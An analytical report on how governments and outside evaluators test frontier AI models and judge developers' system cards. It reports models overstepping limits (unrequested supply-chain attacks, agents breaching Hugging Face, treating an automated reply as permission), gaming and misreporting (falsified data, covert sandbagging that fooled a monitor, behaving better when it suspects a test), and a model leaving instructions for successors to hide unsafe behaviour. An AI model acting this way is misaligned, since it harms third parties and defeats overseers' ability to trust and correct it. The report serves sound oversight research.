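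The press first covered the story on 4 August and named both companies. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described it as part of a growing series of such incidents. OpenAI published its own account, which confirmed the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and pointed out the gap in AISI's instructions. AISI and the two companies continued to investigate together, which would have been harder if the companies had treated the report as a breach of trust.

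AISI used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a simulation isolated from live systems. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

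Part of the problem may have been unclear instructions. After AISI rewrote them to specify that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on outside targets only occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as permission, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

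AISI thought the test's main weakness was that the model might have detected the simulation and either attacked more freely because nothing was real or held back because it was being tested. AISI concluded only that the model could "possibly" try the same thing outside a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's normal safeguards should block such an attempt.

OpenAI had already announced that GPT-6 Astra met the company's threshold for "critical" hacking ability, so the public would have learned little from a finding that the model was skilled. AISI's finding was more awkward for OpenAI because it concerned what the model did with that skill when nobody had asked it to attack. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. However, AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

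### A classified benchmark and a 30-day window

The United States expanded its voluntary system in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's aims as faster AI innovation and better security.

Under the order, federal agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark to test models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). A developer may then give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that this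 is voluntary.

Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. His complaint is fair, but the compulsory assessment probably gives the NSA little evidence about unreleased models, because no company has to hand one over. The agency would have to work from models already on sale or from whatever the developer chose to share.

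Thirty days, or about 21 working days, would be an improvement on the usual access and just over the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. But it is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still be taking part. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The White House finished the framework for this access in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that officials would not disclose who had seen it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a company took part.

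Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and that the process was "productive". Outsiders cannot check this. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to publish the framework so people could see what the government was asking of companies. There may be good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, but they don't obviously apply to the length of the testing period or a list of participants. Because of this secrecy, the best public evidence for voluntary testing comes from Britain.

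### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies undertook to do four things:

- monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into systems they should not touch
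- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well
- set up an independent committee of the board to read both sets of findings and make sure that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn the four steps into law later. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, an academic at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should put so much faith in companies policing themselves.

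The accord may improve safety inside the companies, but it does much less for a government that wants evidence. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four steps requires showing their findings to officials. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards together. Two auditors could therefore approve two companies after very different checks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors, though her own firm sells AI audits and has an interest in the answer. Others have proposed paying assessors from federal funds.

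CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. It is too early to know whether the audits will find anything.

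### Testing without the power to stop a release

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that the testers, including AISI and CAISI, cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms that Executive Order 14409 did not create such a power. A company can learn from the testers that its model attacks people's software without being asked to, and still release it on schedule.

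Supporters reply that developers often act on what testers tell them. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one working day of CAISI's report. A regulator would have struggled even to issue an order that quickly.

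There is also some evidence of wider improvement. AISI's specialists look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from DSIT, the British department that runs AISI, states that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to work with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

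The department has an interest in showing that its institute is useful, and the figure doesn't separate AISI's contribution from work the companies would have done anyway. AISI's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. The ChatGPT Agent case is stronger evidence because it connects a particular report to a particular repair.

But the repair took OpenAI only a day and protected its own customers, so the company's interests matched the public's. Goodwill is least dependable when acting on a finding would hurt the developer most, as it would if the only remedy were to delay a major launch for months while competitors went ahead. Neither of these examples shows what a developer would do in that situation.

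Supporters can fairly answer that a power to block releases would not remove the need for cooperation. Officials would still need to know which models to block, and a developer that feared a ban would have more reason to give testers a weaker version of the model, less time to test it or less candid answers from staff. A government might gain a veto but lose some of the evidence it needs to use it well. How much it would lose depends on whether the law could also compel companies to hand over that evidence.

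## The case for treating company documents as statements by an interested party

Government testers usually get days or weeks with a model, so they also depend on what its developer has written about it. Sceptics would treat that material like testimony from a witness who stands to gain from the verdict. The developer may be honest, and may be the only party with direct knowledge of what happened, but sceptics would still want to know which of its claims someone else can confirm.

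On this view, a system card is testimony from an interested party, because the company chose the tests, ran most of them, decided what score would be worrying and wrote up the results. Officials should still read it, because it often contains facts available nowhere else. But they should not write "the model lacks this ability" when all they know is that its maker reported a low score. How much they should discount the company's claims can be put in numbers and varies from claim to claim, so they should start by sorting the claims.

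### Inside one system card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card covers how often Astra refuses harmful requests, how easily users can trick it into complying, whether it follows its instructions, and whether monitoring would catch it if it didn't. It describes the training data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and some filtering.

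The most important part for a government applies the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on dangerous abilities. The framework sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical for hacking, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for release.

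Several outside organisations tested Astra first. They included Irregular, a security company, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

| OpenAI's claim about Astra | Checks by anyone else |
|---|---|
| It resists attempts to trick it into helping attackers | Customers can try this themselves; SecureBio and four private organisations tested the safeguards before release |
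| It beats most experts at virology troubleshooting | SecureBio reported a similar score |
| Its hacking ability is Critical | Irregular found a large jump, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| It is better aligned (less prone to misbehave) than GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI and Apollo Research each tested part of this |
| Its biological ability is not Critical | Outside scientists supplied data, but OpenAI reports the results of the four tests behind the verdict |
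| Its self-improvement ability is below High | None reported |
| OpenAI monitors and contains it during internal use | None reported |

An ordinary customer can check Astra's safeguards much better than its dangerous capabilities. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that attackers could use a flaw) with its normal safeguards, and 92 per cent with the looser settings for vetted security professionals. A member of the public who tried to reproduce OpenAI's hacking results would therefore mostly measure refusals.

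### How well the verdicts are supported

The virology result is the best confirmed. SecureBio wrote the test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Human virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. Astra scored 55.8 per cent when OpenAI ran the test, and 57.8 per cent when SecureBio ran it and left out the questions the model refused to answer. Astra's two scores are close enough for officials to rely on.

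The Critical rating for hacking has mixed support. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's specialists told Astra to break into a widely used browser without hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to take greater control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

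Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results can be right because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and run for more than a day. But the success that matters most for the threshold happened in OpenAI's own laboratory, and the company is withholding the names of the products while their makers fix the flaws. Officials can probably accept OpenAI's verdict anyway because it committed the company to tighter safeguards, although it also advertised how capable the model was.

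The self-improvement verdict is reassuring and has much weaker support. In the main test, Astra had to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It found 32 (78.05 per cent). OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High, but the written account does not give the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra missed it by one bug or by eight. The company ran four other tests, some built on public models and competitions that outsiders could use, but the text does not explain what score on those would count as High.

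To support the claim that Astra is better aligned, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had both models continue them. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which had three days for its tests, found a bigger difference in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

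But at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI printed that judgment deep in the card. The card's summary, which OpenAI also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026), states that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and mentions the problem only briefly.

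### Choosing the tests and running them weakly

A card can mislead readers even when everything in it is true, for example through the choice of tests. OpenAI dropped three older hacking tests from the Astra card, two of them because models had begun to score too highly for the results to be useful. It also replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological ability. The reasons were sensible, and the company reported results from the outgoing biology tests one last time. Astra fell below the threshold on both the old and new biology tests, so the replacement did not change the verdict.

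The company can also remove results after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI removed a comparison chart from its section on how often Astra reasoned about being graded or monitored, "to reduce confusion". It recorded the change in the change log, so later readers know that a chart was removed. They would have no similar record of a test that OpenAI ran and never reported.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the published score is a real score. OpenAI tests hands-on laboratory knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions and treats 80 per cent, or 48 correct answers, as a warning level. Astra got 38 right and refused many of the others. If refusals count as correct, its total rises to 54. OpenAI published both figures. If it had published only the lower one, the system card would still have been accurate, but readers would have thought Astra was well short of the warning level. Testing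 a helpful-only version could have narrowed the gap between the two figures.

One of the retired biology tests had a different fault. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Only one was right each time, so anyone who knew that could score 20 per cent by guessing. Astra and a helpful-only version both scored zero, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent. The zero scores are better evidence of a problem with the test than of harmlessness. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of Astra had worked out how many proteins were right from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

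The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, has accused Anthropic of weak elicitation too. In *Claude Opus 5*, he criticised the long-running research tests in the model's system card.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could produce the same misleading result even if the testers worked hard. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers, though the same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

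Astra was instructed to do this, so its behavior isn't evidence that it does so by choice. Still, every reassuring score in the card depends on the assumption that the model was trying. Outside evaluators must make the same assumption, but they can bring their own methods for testing it. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic used its own model as the grader when it checked its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging.

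### Thresholds that the company can rewrite

OpenAI sets the thresholds that it uses to judge its own models. In one of its tests for Critical biological ability, the model predicts whether altered versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528, below the provisional threshold of 0.600. A simple method that uses a freely available model scored 0.288. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.500, Astra would have crossed one of the four thresholds. For the three new tests, the company admitted that thresholds were difficult to set, consulted 14 outside experts and expected to revise its methods.

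One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns help with making new biological or chemical weapons. It used to cover a model that could "significantly help threat actors". In the spring of 2026, Anthropic narrowed its description of the danger to a model that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argued that the new threshold was strictly harder to cross. He also noticed that Anthropic's policy described the change as a revision, while its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) described it as a clarification.

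There is a reasonable case for the new wording. If a shortage of brilliant virologists is what stops attackers from designing new pathogens, then the threshold should depend on whether a model can replace them. Mowshowitz doubted that the shortage was the only obstacle, and he seems right that "clarification" was a poor description of the change.

In June, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it might well have crossed it under the earlier wording. An official who compared only the verdicts from one card to the next would have seen no change.

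### Late reports and early use

Even a system card published on release day is too late to inform a government's view of the release, unless the company has shared a draft. Some evidence can come even later. Anthropic had promised to write a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might cause serious harm through its own actions, for each frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, after it had released the model's *System Card* (2026), whose change log begins on 6 February.

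Customers had the model a few days before they could read the argument that it was safe. The delay was minor, and the report concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". On the day the report appeared, Anthropic also changed the card's description of its promise from "all future models" to "all future frontier models", and said the new wording matched the original commitment.

Developers also use models long before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The card followed 27 days later.

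In the meantime, OpenAI was tightening its controls on a model it was already running. It paused work that did not meet the new rules, so some of its work with Astra had been going on under weaker ones. It also restricted Astra for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. A government that waited for the card would have learned the details only after these events, even though a model that can attack computer networks can also be dangerous inside the company.

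### What Stanford measured

Individual cards show how disclosure can go wrong, but only a survey can show how much companies disclose in general. The best-known is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual Stanford University study. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions, worth one point each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

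The fall in the average score is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, says it added questions, made several existing ones harder and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. These changes could lower the average even if no company had become more secretive. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is therefore stronger than the two averages alone can support. It is safer to conclude that disclosure is low than that it is declining.

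Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which assessed the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, records what the company disclosed for each question, explains the scoring decision and gives an invented example of an answer that would earn the point. OpenAI earned one point in total across the first 29 questions, which cover data, computing and resources such as energy and water. It earned that point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

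OpenAI described its data processing as "rigorous filtering", and the researchers gave this description no credit because it contained no substantive information. Their example of a good answer lists six steps, including removing any test questions from the training data. The single sentence on data in the Astra card would probably get no credit either.

This omission makes the risk results harder to interpret. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to attack known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI built a second test from flaws published after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Without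 knowing what is in the training data, an outsider can't tell how far to trust the ExploitBench score.

Companies can get such facts wrong themselves. Anthropic had to correct its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 because the card misstated which data from ARC-AGI-1, a public reasoning test, the company had used in training. An outsider would have had little chance of catching the mistake.

The index is a limited guide to danger. A question about water use counts as much as any other, and the researchers score what a company tells the public, which may be less than it tells a government. They also score whether a company answered, so false answers could earn full marks. The index does not examine how completely developers report their dangerous-capability tests. Comparisons of that kind are often informal. For example, in *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared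 with Anthropic's.

### What the developers can answer

Developers can point out that their system cards contain many unflattering findings. OpenAI reported that Astra's misbehaviour had become harder to detect from its chain of thought. It also published AISI's estimate that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, up from under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), it acknowledged greater uncertainty after incidents during its hacking evaluations.

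No law required most of this detail, even where companies must publish a safety framework. Discounting every page equally would also give developers a reason to stop publishing it. A company that publishes its failed tests gets criticised for them, and it could give critics much less to work with by publishing a ten-page card instead.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks system cards are advertising, and a reason to give more credit to admissions that hurt the company than to reassurances that help it. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about selection, because a company can be candid about ten bad results and leave out an eleventh. It doesn't help with thresholds either, because a company can report its scores honestly and still choose a threshold that suits it.

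Developers also argue that some omissions protect the public. OpenAI left out how Astra's attacks worked because the affected software might still be vulnerable. It also withheld its detailed scenarios for biological attacks and published a summary of a longer internal report on its safeguards. Anthropic removed passages from its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, partly to prevent misuse and partly because they were commercially sensitive.

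The argument for secrecy is convincing for attack methods, but not for the score at which OpenAI would consider a model High for self-improvement. The text of the Astra card omits that score, though an attacker could do nothing with it. Companies can also withhold material from the public and still show it to officials. OpenAI showed its biological scenarios to selected third parties, and Anthropic let some outside reviewers read the passages it had removed, so both companies already have ways to share sensitive material in confidence.

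## The case for independent evaluators inside the companies

An employee who works on safety can often tell which tests the developer dropped and what its staff thought of the ones they kept, but an outsider who reads the system card can't. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with nearly the same access as that employee. They work in the developer's offices, use its systems, question its staff and publish their own conclusions.

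Anthropic and OpenAI both promised on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators into their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that day urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He pledged to have independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Sam Altman then promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, on very different terms.

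### Why a test of the finished model can come too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so even a flawless test of the final version could not have caught it.

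Apollo worries that a misaligned model could do damage while only its developer is using it, for example by tampering with its successor. The model could also start a "rogue deployment", the term METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses for a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

The danger also depends on the company. A misbehaving model may do little harm if someone reads the alerts and shuts it down, but a great deal if the monitors cover only some of the places where it runs. METR therefore assessed companies as a whole, and it designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to releases. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model's means through an ordinary account, but its opportunities depend on the company's safeguards, which someone has to examine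 from the inside.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which made Apollo's results on Astra hard to interpret. Logs of a model's everyday work for employees avoid much of this problem, because the tasks weren't set up as tests.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on one danger, which it calls subversion: a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to support four claims before it can safely continue:

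- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Someone would detect any reasoning about it.

An outsider with a few days' access can investigate the claim about tests, but investigating the others requires training records, internal logs and details of the monitoring. Training can go wrong in this way. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI looked for this behaviour and published what it found, but embedded evaluators would matter most when a developer neither looked for such problems nor disclosed them.

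METR wants evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators also need enough time to use that access. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents.

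### The conditions in the open letter

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. The signatories wanted every frontier developer to accept at least five conditions:

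- Evaluators have full editorial control. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on what they find.
- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board directly. The company can ask only for time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
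- Companies do not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data can stay off limits.

Some signatories stood to gain from such a programme, including the head of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that signed an agreement with OpenAI two months later, and staff from METR and SecureBio. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, however. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and to wider access for other researchers.

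### What the companies agreed to

METR's team had started work at Anthropic by 15 October, when the company announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's French report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, detail the terms. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those two evaluators' terms.

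| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods, including training runs and intermediate checkpoints | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and transcripts |
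| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information it cannot technically supply, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns | Anything beyond the agreed list; Transluce can ask for more |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team like colleagues | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
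| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto over findings | Employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
| Right to describe limits | METR can publicly dispute redactions without revealing the content | Apollo can explain redactions, unanswered questions and refused attestations | Transluce will list its requests, OpenAI's answers and their effect on its conclusions |

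Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.

Anthropic's terms come closer to those in the open letter. The main exception is model architecture, which Anthropic fears could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Those details could matter for safety if, for example, a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic also keeps METR's embedded team apart from other METR researchers, even those who work with the company on different projects.

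Only METR has these terms, however. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

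The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes much of the point of having Transluce inside OpenAI. Supporters of embedded evaluation want it mainly because outsiders cannot see unreleased models. Transluce will see at least one but cannot tell the public what it finds. The category of "other non-public information" could also cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator reads. Transluce does have two useful protections, since a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings and it can take disputes directly to that committee.

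METR's work at OpenAI is less settled. OpenAI intends to let METR look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR would set its own priorities within that run and use checkpoints and monitoring records. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the alignment assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

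Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different job. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a government should not count it as an audit.

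### OpenAI's attestation rule

Apollo's agreement includes an unusual rule about conversations with employees. In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that the company switched off a monitoring tool for part of a training run.

OpenAI must approve an engineer before Apollo's evaluators can talk to them. If an engineer who isn't on the approved list approaches them, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes a confidential tip-off very difficult.

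Apollo cannot then simply publish what the engineer said. It can ask OpenAI to attest that the tool was off, and publish the information if OpenAI does. If Apollo can establish the fact itself, perhaps by finding a gap in the monitoring records, it does not need OpenAI's statement. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no proof, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Attestation is also among the protocols in OpenAI's announcement of the whole programme, so other evaluators may face a similar rule.

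Some check of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be wrong or pass on hearsay, as some of MI6's sources on Iraq did. But Apollo could deal with that risk by labelling a statement unconfirmed. The rule also gives the company a say over the wording, so it could soften an engineer's blunt remark, much as criticism of Curveball became milder when CIA officials wrote it down.

The closest parallel is an intelligence service controlling how a partner service uses its reports, as the BND did when it set conditions on public use of Curveball's claims. OpenAI similarly decides which employees Apollo meets and whether to confirm what they say. It can also withhold some of the records Apollo would need to prove the point independently.

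Apollo does have the right to tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A similar right would have made a real difference in 2003, when Colin Powell's audience at the United Nations never learned that the BND could not verify Curveball's story. A single refusal may mean little, since the company could be unsure of the facts. Several refusals on the same subject would be a serious warning, provided that Apollo can describe the subject clearly enough for readers to notice the pattern.

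### The September promise and the three dismissals

Many safety researchers objected that the November agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of staff concerns they wouldn't know to ask about.

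The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones went further and argued that an investigation cannot be independent if its subject has the final say over so much of it. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but the article's main factual points match the evaluators' own descriptions of their terms.

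OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which suggests that access may grow, though the details are not final.

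Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots as valuable work with credible partners, but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from a much stronger commitment. He noticed that its announcement left out Altman's pledge and linked the pilots to the White House Accord, whose outside check on monitoring is a much easier promise to keep.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October had already raised doubts about the programme. The three said afterwards that they feared the company was backing away from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement he called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

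OpenAI's reply about standards and future access addresses the complaint about the programme but does not explain why the three lost their jobs. Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, and the timing alone does not prove that OpenAI fired anyone for supporting embedded evaluators. Korbak knew the outside evaluators' work first-hand, so his view of the access they need deserves attention, though he has also fallen out with the company he is criticising.

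The dismissals could make the evaluators' work harder even if they were unrelated to it. The open letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but its conditions don't include the same protection for employees who speak to them. An employee who has just seen three colleagues in safety lose their jobs may be less frank in an interview, especially one the company arranged.

### Accenture, METR and the question of money

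On the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and safeguards and trying to provoke the models into misbehaving. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

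This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. The condition allows a fee unless the amount depends on the findings, and nothing suggests that it does. But the letter also rules out "other significant commercial business", and a joint investment on this scale gives the two companies a shared financial interest. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic describing how Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI in many industries. Accenture could also lose some of these customers if it concluded that the leading models were unsafe to use.

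Anthropic presented that experience as a strength, and Accenture may spot problems in everyday use that a research group would overlook. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. That would make it less dependent on Anthropic but no less dependent on the AI industry. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty when it said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

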